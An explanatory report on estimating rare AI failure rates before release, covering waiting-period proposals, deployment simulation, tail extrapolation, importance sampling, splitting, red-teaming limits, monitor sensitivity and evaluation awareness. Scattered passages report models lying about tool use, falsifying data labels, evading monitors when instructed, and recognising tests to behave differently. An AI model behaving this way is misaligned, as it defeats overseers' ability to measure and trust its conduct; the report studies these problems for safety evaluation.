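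Under this rule, a service that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions passes, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 12%. A service whose true failure rate is 8% will pass about 99% of the time. On the questions it should refuse, the model can answer 15 of 300 and still pass, which gives an upper bound of nearly 8%. Even a perfect score on the 1,000 questions would only lower the bound to 0.3%.

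These percentages apply to the provider's own questions, most of which are much more provocative than those ordinary users ask, so the failure rate in daily use should be far lower. How much lower depends on the operational profile, which the test doesn't measure. The sample is large enough to detect a service that often gives prohibited answers, but too small to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

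### Proposed waits before a model helps build its successor

The main proposals of 2026 would delay a model's use inside the company that built it. AI companies increasingly use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines possible US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later lengthen this period substantially.

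Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and may increase it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. So extra time can reduce risk even when nobody uses it to run the model, a benefit the rule of three doesn't measure.

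Amodei presents the waiting period as a limit on speed, comparing it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The passage that proposes 60 to 90 days doesn't relate that length to a failure rate or a number of test runs.

His critics have also judged the length of the wait by how much it would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and recommends a longer one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest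 because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts concern technology that doesn't exist yet, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude models will follow once AI begins to improve itself. The waits would then total 12 weeks.

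In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that companies use a new model version internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The required wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. The count would begin when the company filed a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents, with an auditor, so that the company couldn't test one version and then use another. Training could continue during the wait. Wang fears that developers would otherwise submit fewer versions for testing.

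She expects the period to grow because more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly. Her examples are models that work in large groups, take on long tasks or keep memories. This argument concerns *L* and supports a longer wait for such models, but choosing between 30 days and 90 would require data on how long these failures take to develop.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes the strictest proposal. It suggests that companies should conduct AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier, and calls this a best guess. One reason is to delay the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Another is that the public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

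The same document separately proposes a numerical limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below, for example, 1% per month. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is enormously high compared with the FAA's one in a billion per flight hour. No test could measure such a risk by waiting for failures, since the first failure would be irreversible. The document does not derive the nine months from this limit.

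The table uses the invoice-paying agent to estimate roughly what a developer could achieve by testing for the whole of each period, with no time spent on preparation. It assumes 20,000 supervised tasks a day and that the tasks are independent.

| Period | Where it comes from | 95% upper bound if no task fails | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | UK AISI on Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 in 20,000 | 6% |
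| 8 days | UK AISI on Claude Opus 4.5, SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | 1 in 53,000 | 15% |
| 10 days | Wang's starting point | 1 in 67,000 | 18% |
| 14 days | Anthropic's own wait | 1 in 93,000 | 24% |
| 20 business days | EU code of practice | 1 in 133,000 | 33% |
| 30 days | Maximum in the US framework | 1 in 200,000 | 45% |
| 60 days | Lower end of Amodei's range | 1 in 400,000 | 70% |
| 90 days | Upper end of Amodei's and Wang's ranges | 1 in 600,000 | 83% |
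| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 1 in 1.8 million | More than 99% |

Only the nine-month period is longer than the 150 days of testing needed to show that the agent's failure rate is below one in a million. That is a coincidence, because the time needed depends on how many tasks the developer can check each day. At 300,000 tasks a day, the same test would take ten days. A rule that required both a certain number of independent exposures and a minimum number of days to catch slow failures would be easier to justify than any of these periods alone.

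### Delaying public release without delaying internal use

Testing just before public release comes too late to prevent failures that have already happened inside the company. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 in a pilot before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that, before release, thieves could steal a powerful model, employees could misuse it, or the model could interfere with research while working inside the company. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but also wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before employees use a model widely.

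*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only a model's public release can make matters worse. The company keeps using the model to build a better one, so the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. If the internal model has harmful aims and passes them on to its successor, the successor may be able to hide those aims or persuade the people in charge to let it pass by the time it is tested for public release. Outside researchers and governments will have had no chance to study the earlier model. The essay's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later.

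The essay also gives good reasons for such delays. Holding back a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons probably reduces the danger in the short term and gives defenders time to prepare. It also keeps competitors from using the model to speed up their own research or training on its answers. The essay suggests, with little confidence, that the benefits of release are larger. It recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

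In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that a company should not use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company's safeguards can't stop a user from building a weapon, they can't be trusted to detect sabotage inside its own data centre.

This doesn't quite follow, because the two settings have different operational profiles. Among millions of users, some will repeatedly try to get help with a weapon, while a few hundred vetted employees probably won't. A model may therefore be too risky for the public because of misuse but still fairly safe inside the company. Conversely, a model that is harmless in ordinary conversations may fail when it has access to training data and to the computers that run the next model.

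Patel's proposal would, however, produce far more evidence than a closed test of the same length. If the public gave the invoice agent 10 million tasks a day, it would complete 900 million in 90 days. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 300 million, compared with one in 600,000 for the supervised test. Users would bear the harm of any failures during that time, and someone would have to notice them. Hardly any of those tasks would involve training a new AI model, so the bound would provide very little evidence about sabotage during AI research, which the wait is meant to prevent. To test for such sabotage, the company would have to run the model under supervision on the company's own research tasks before relying on it.

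## Estimating AI failures too rare to appear in the test

At 20,000 supervised tasks a day, the developer of the invoice-paying agent would need four years to rule out a failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks. All of the proposed waiting periods are much shorter. A developer who wants an answer sooner can make each trial cheaper and run many more of them. The developer can also measure how close each trial came to failing, or provoke failures deliberately and then correct the estimate to account for this. These last two methods need far fewer trials than the rule of three, but their assumptions are hardest to check for the rarest failures.

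### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI makes trials cheaper by reusing real conversations, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count known kinds, such as inventing the results of a web search. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is public, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast.

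The replayed messages follow the older model's operational profile, including odd requests that test writers would not think of. No customer has to wait and no employee has to read every reply, so *r* in the formula *n*/*r* + *L* depends mainly on computing power.

The researchers mainly tested the method on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Before the release, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, including about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from after its release, which they needed to check the forecasts. They did not replay all of the conversations.

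OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Rate with the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
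|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was far too low and wrongly implied that this behaviour would become rarer. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real service. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

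Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor would have been about as accurate, on average, as simulation. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8, but a developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much. The better argument for simulation is that it can reveal a change at all. Across the releases studied, when a rate changed by at least that factor, simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time.

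Replayed conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations.

### How rare a failure replay can find

Deployment simulation is still direct sampling, so the usual arithmetic limits it. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers collected about 200,000 conversations from each of the earlier models, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no case of such behaviour. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

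1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A 95% chance would take 30 million conversations.

Failures that nobody anticipated are harder to find than known ones. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, the detection limit is about one in 35,000 conversations. For a single kind that the graders were already looking for, the rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000.

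An unreleased agent must not take real actions during a replay, such as paying invoices, so the researchers had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a third model pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The developer of the invoice agent could build a simulated bank in the same way and replay last year's invoices.

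Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Outside evaluators can therefore get a rough idea of common failures, but 100,000 conversations are too few to learn much about rare ones.

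### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request in a test might still comply with it once in a thousand attempts. A test that records only whether each reply was harmful does not measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful reply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

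The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. A tester draws queries from the mix expected in deployment, estimates the elicitation probability *p* of each one, and converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line once ψ is high enough. The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores:

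ln(share above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Among *n* queries in deployment, the worst should have a score that about one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and the tester converts this score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, and a straight line means that it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. A tester who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure, yet the scores from those same queries imply that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that fails one time in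 ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the other forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model seem safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

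The amount of computation needed depends on how the tester measures each probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a computer can calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence without generating any replies. This takes little computation, but it ignores all the other ways to give the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but this required generating at least a million replies.

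Nobody has shown how far the line can be extended before its estimates become unreliable. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. For the invoice agent, that would mean using a test of 3,000 invoices to estimate failures over 3 million, which the agent would process in about seven hours after release.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures.

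The invoice agent's test could easily fail to meet the second condition. Invoices with changed bank details make up one task in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 invoices has only about a 10% chance of including any. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary invoices, and extrapolating from them doesn't measure the risk from invoices with changed bank details.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that its highest scores lie on a straight line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. The training also made leaks much less likely. But they acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. A developer who uses this approach needs other measurements that played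 no part in the training. (In one such check of 8,064 longer replies, the trained model never leaked the password.)

### Making failures common and correcting for it

A tester who suspects where failures come from can fill the test with those cases and then give each one less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With *k* trials, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*k*) × the sum of [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*),

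where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of trial *xᵢ* in real use, *q*(*xᵢ*) is its probability in the test, and *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the trial fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the developer fills half of a 20,000-task test with invoices whose bank details have changed. In real use, only one task in 10,000 is such an invoice, so each one in the test gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the agent mishandles one in a hundred of these invoices, the supervisors will find about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate in real use is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. The supervisors can check all 20,000 tasks in a day. They would have to check 100 million tasks to find 100 such failures in an ordinary mix, which would take almost 14 years.

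The saving applies only to failures of the suspected kind. Each ordinary invoice in this test has a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would add 2/20,000, or one in 10,000, to the estimate. All the changed-details failures together add only a hundredth of that. If none of the 10,000 ordinary invoices fails, their failure rate could still be as high as one in 3,300 by the rule of three, so the developer has a precise estimate only for the suspected kind of failure.

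In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a model's replies. They create an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Another AI model judges which replies are harmful. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimate becomes erratic if the two versions differ too much, so they mix the versions or switch to the original partway through a reply.

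Testing one reply per request can understate how many requests a model will answer harmfully. Researchers gave five small open models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT set. When each model gave only its most likely reply, four of the five each answered no more than 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies to every request, those four had given at least one harmful reply to between 18% and 74% of the requests. Using importance sampling, the researchers matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while needing 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have a 5% chance of including a single harmful one.

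Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording. When the researchers used another model to rephrase the requests, with no intent to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, it rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer would therefore need estimates for many wordings and need to know how often people use each one. The method also requires the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't get. The researchers have tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason step by step before replying.

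In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. They studied a tiny model trained on children's stories and estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a story off, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep changes that make the story harder to read. It then corrects the estimates for this bias. With about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. Some of the lowest estimates still changed substantially when they doubled the length of their runs, so they trust those only to the right order of magnitude.

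### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The tester defines a series of events *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each closer to the failure than the one before, so that no trial can fail without passing through them all. Then

P(failure) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × … × P(failure given the last event).

Six stages that each have a probability of one in ten give a failure rate of one in a million.

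For the invoice agent, the developer might score each task by the probability that the agent assigns to paying an account that isn't on file. The test begins with 1,000 ordinary invoices. The program keeps the 100 with the highest scores and sets the threshold at their lowest score. It then makes small random changes to these invoices. It keeps a change only if the score stays above the threshold and the changed invoices still occur in realistic proportions. After 900 new trials, it again keeps the top tenth and raises the threshold. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million would take six stages, or 5,500 trials in total, compared with 3 million for the rule of three.

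Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting in a method called RARETRAP, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models. They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and, in most of the models, for replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. RARETRAP can finish after as few as 200 evaluations, but only if at least 10% of them show the behaviour, in which case it just counts those that do. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open models. When the behaviour was rarer, RARETRAP took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

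Even the rarer failures measured were common by the standards of this problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 3,700 evaluations gave an estimate of one overlong reply in about 3,000. Direct sampling would probably have found one or two in the same number of evaluations, so splitting made the estimate steadier but did not measure a much rarer failure than direct sampling could. The researchers compared their estimates with direct counts in four cases and found close agreement. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

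RARETRAP also measures risk under an artificial mix of prompts. It uses the vocabulary of a second language model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings that real users would seldom type. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates to expect in deployment.

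Splitting has been used to estimate much lower probabilities in very small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often models with one to four layers would choose a particular next token. The true rates, known from more than 4 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu changed the model's activations, which can vary smoothly, instead of changing the text a little at a time.

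Importance sampling methods that searched through input texts often found none that produced the rarest tokens, and so returned an estimate of zero. Another existing method gave estimates that were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its estimates were more scattered and some were far too low. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that usually overestimates.

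An estimate of zero from importance sampling deserves particular suspicion, because the tester may have missed the inputs that cause failures. The tester also can't use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate, because the inputs weren't chosen the way real users choose them.

### What the estimates depend on

Every rate in this section applies to a particular mix of inputs, which the tester has to know. Deployment simulation takes this mix from the previous model's users, who may ask for different things once a more capable model arrives. A company's first product has no earlier users. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Small differences in the mix can matter a great deal for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes can be almost identical by standard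 measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough.

Extrapolation and splitting also need a score that rises as the system approaches failure, and importance sampling needs something similar to find the cases worth testing more often. Such a score exists when an agent gradually becomes less sure which account is correct, but not when a programming fault appears only for invoice numbers with exactly ten digits, because tests on nine-digit numbers show no sign of the fault. Dorman and colleagues suggest that experts construct a smoother substitute score when the behaviour is nearly always absent, but the substitute has to track the real failure. Deployment simulation doesn't need a score of this kind, which is one reason to trust it more for the failures it can detect.

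All of this relies on judges that can recognise a failure. Suppose an AI grader wrongly flags one correct payment in 10,000, and the agent fails once in a million tasks. About 100 of every 101 flagged payments will be false alarms. People can correct this with little work, since 3 million tasks would produce only about 300 flagged payments to check. To correct for failures that the grader misses, they would also have to read a great many payments that it passed.

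None of these methods does much about *L*, the time a failure takes to develop. Deployment simulation, for example, generates only one reply per conversation.

### Why red-teaming doesn't give a rate

Red-teamers look for any input that makes a system fail, and they change their approach whenever something works. This is an efficient way to find failures, but it gives little information about how often they will occur. The overall failure rate is *p* = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + …, where *pᵢ* is the failure rate in situation *i* and *wᵢ* is the share of real use that the situation makes up. Red-teamers can find a situation where *pᵢ* is high, but they don't measure *wᵢ*.

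Suppose a red-teamer finds an invoice wording that makes the agent pay a stranger half the time, and the released agent will handle 10 million invoices a day. If one real invoice in 10,000 has that wording, the agent will make 500 such payments a day. If one in 10 million does, it will make one every two days. The red-team report would be the same in both cases. Importance sampling could correct for the difference if the red-teamer had picked each wording with a known probability, but people who follow hunches can't say what those probabilities were.

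One of OpenAI's standard evaluations consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether its results predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. Among 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the evaluation gave the right direction in 7, hardly better than chance, while deployment simulation gave the right direction in 12.

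Jones and colleagues point out that searching for failures can also make them seem more or less likely than they are. An optimiser may find an input so strange that no user would send it, or it may search among the wrong kinds of input and miss a failure that many users will encounter. A red-team exercise that finds nothing therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate, however many attempts it involved.

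Red-teaming remains necessary for failures that people cause on purpose, because their frequency isn't fixed. A wording that appears in one invoice in 10 million today may appear in thousands of invoices tomorrow if a fraudster publishes it. A developer who knows of an attack that works half the time has good reason to fix it before release, even if no customer has used it.

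## Where behaviour under supervision differs from behaviour in use

The calculations so far assume that supervisors notice every failure and that a system behaves the same way under supervision as it will after release. A longer test makes up for failures that supervisors miss at random, but more tasks of the same kind will not reveal failures that occur only in situations the test cannot reach.

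### Failures that supervisors miss

The sensitivity of a check, *s*, is the probability that it catches a failure when one occurs. A task then produces a visible failure with probability *ps*, and the number of failure-free tasks needed for a 95% bound becomes

*n* ≈ 3/(*ps*).

If the invoice agent's supervisors catch 60% of harmful failures, the developer needs 5 million tasks instead of 3 million, and the test takes 250 days instead of 150. A developer who stops after 150 days has shown only that the failure rate is below one in 600,000.

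Checks also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of correct tasks will produce 3,000 false alarms over 3 million tasks, in which an agent at the limit fails about three times. Investigators have to review 20 alarms a day without dismissing a real failure. If they dismiss one real failure in ten, overall sensitivity falls from 60% to 54%, and the test lengthens to 278 days.

People are poor at this kind of work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The invoice agent's failures are 10,000 times rarer than those targets. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* also describes early evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without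 enough scrutiny. Supervisors may therefore become less likely to notice a failure as the agent's clean record grows and the developer relies on it more.

A developer can measure sensitivity by planting known failures among the tasks. If supervisors find 60 of 100, the true detection rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, so a cautious developer would assume 50% and plan for 300 days. This method may still overestimate sensitivity, because planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones and frequent planting keeps supervisors more alert than usual.

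Testers may have no real examples of the most serious failures with which to check a monitor. OpenAI uses an AI monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), level 4 has only appeared as a false positive or in synthetic cases made to check the monitor. The monitor gave GPT-6 Astra no level 4 ratings in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. If the monitor catches every such action, their rate is below one in 18,000. If it catches 60% of them, the bound is one in 11,000, but nobody knows what share it catches. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

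### Failures that supervisors prevent

A supervisor who steps in protects people but can hide whether the agent was making a mistake. Suppose a supervisor stops the invoice agent from paying an unfamiliar account. The account may belong to a fraudster, or the supplier may have changed banks. Say supervisors block 30 such payments in 3 million tasks. If all 30 were wrong, the failure rate is about one in 100,000. If none was wrong and nothing else failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a million. The developer can usually find out whether a payment was wrong by calling the supplier.

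When a safety driver brakes in a self-driving car and no collision follows, the driver may have prevented a crash or may have been too cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors must use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They start a simulation at the moment of intervention, let the driving software continue, and see whether the car hits anything. The simulation may also have to model how other road users would have reacted.

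In 2020, Schwall and colleagues simulated what Waymo's automated cars would have done if their drivers had not taken over. Over 6.1 million miles, they counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, of which 18 had happened and 29 occurred only in simulation. Counting only the real contacts would have missed more than half. But the result depends on the model of other people's reactions, and Salako and Muhammad caution that such simulations may not be definitive.

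### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A correct count of failures can still mislead if it doesn't record what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad consider an automated car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to an imagined assessor who begins 90% confident that the monitor meets its engineering target and wants to reach 95%.

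Until a failure occurs, the amount of testing needed is the same whether or not the records would distinguish the two kinds of failure. After a single failure, the amounts differ greatly. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly a thousandth as many.

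An assessor who can't tell missed dangers from needless interventions can end up more confident in a monitor than one who can. A good monitor's rare failures might nearly all be needless interventions, in which case a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed doesn't get this evidence. If an assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, seeing one miss reduces their confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

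These are worst cases with illustrative numbers, and many reasonable prior beliefs would require far less testing. When the records are incomplete, testers can calculate the confidence for every possible breakdown of the failures and use the lowest. Recording the details from the start is better. The invoice agent's log should show whether it paid a stranger or deleted a record, along with the software version and the input the agent received beforehand.

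### Models that recognise a test

Careful record-keeping can't fix the problem created by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

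These scores measure what a model can identify when asked. They don't show that it would make the same judgement unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues also couldn't check whether the models answered honestly, and the scores changed with the wording of the question and with which model had written the real transcripts.

Evaluators therefore also look for signs during tests that a model is aware of being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days. In one exercise the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but it falsified none in 20,000 control runs that explained the harm false labels would do. By the rule of three, the control runs give an upper bound of one in 6,700 on the rate of falsification under those conditions. But across Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one.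 Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo had similarly concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have been partly due to its awareness of being tested.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, as Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did. When the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, the readings suggested that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)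 objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without one, readers can't tell whether the true rate of misbehaviour is higher or lower than the audit found.

If awareness were random, a longer test could compensate for it. Suppose the agent recognises the test in a share *g* of tasks and always behaves well in those. The number of tasks needed is then

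*n* ≈ 3/(*ps*(1 − *g*)).

With *g* at one half, the invoice agent's test doubles to 300 days, or 500 days if supervisors also miss 40% of failures. The formula underestimates the time needed, because it is accurate only if the tasks the agent recognises are no more likely than others to tempt it into a failure. Tests built around an opportunity to misbehave may well be the easiest to recognise. If the agent recognises every task in which it would otherwise fail, the test will never show a failure, however long it lasts.

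The *2026 International AI Safety Report* concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed test awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

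### Why identical test results can hide different systems

*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu) gives a more general argument, which doesn't require a model to recognise anything. An evaluator runs a system and reads the transcripts to certify that its risk in use is below some limit. The test can produce only certain histories, meaning sequences of events leading up to a decision. Suppose real use also produces a set of histories, *B*, that the test never reaches. For any safe system, there is then a possible unsafe system that behaves identically on every history the test can reach but fails on *B*. Both systems produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities in the test, so no analysis of those transcripts can tell them apart.

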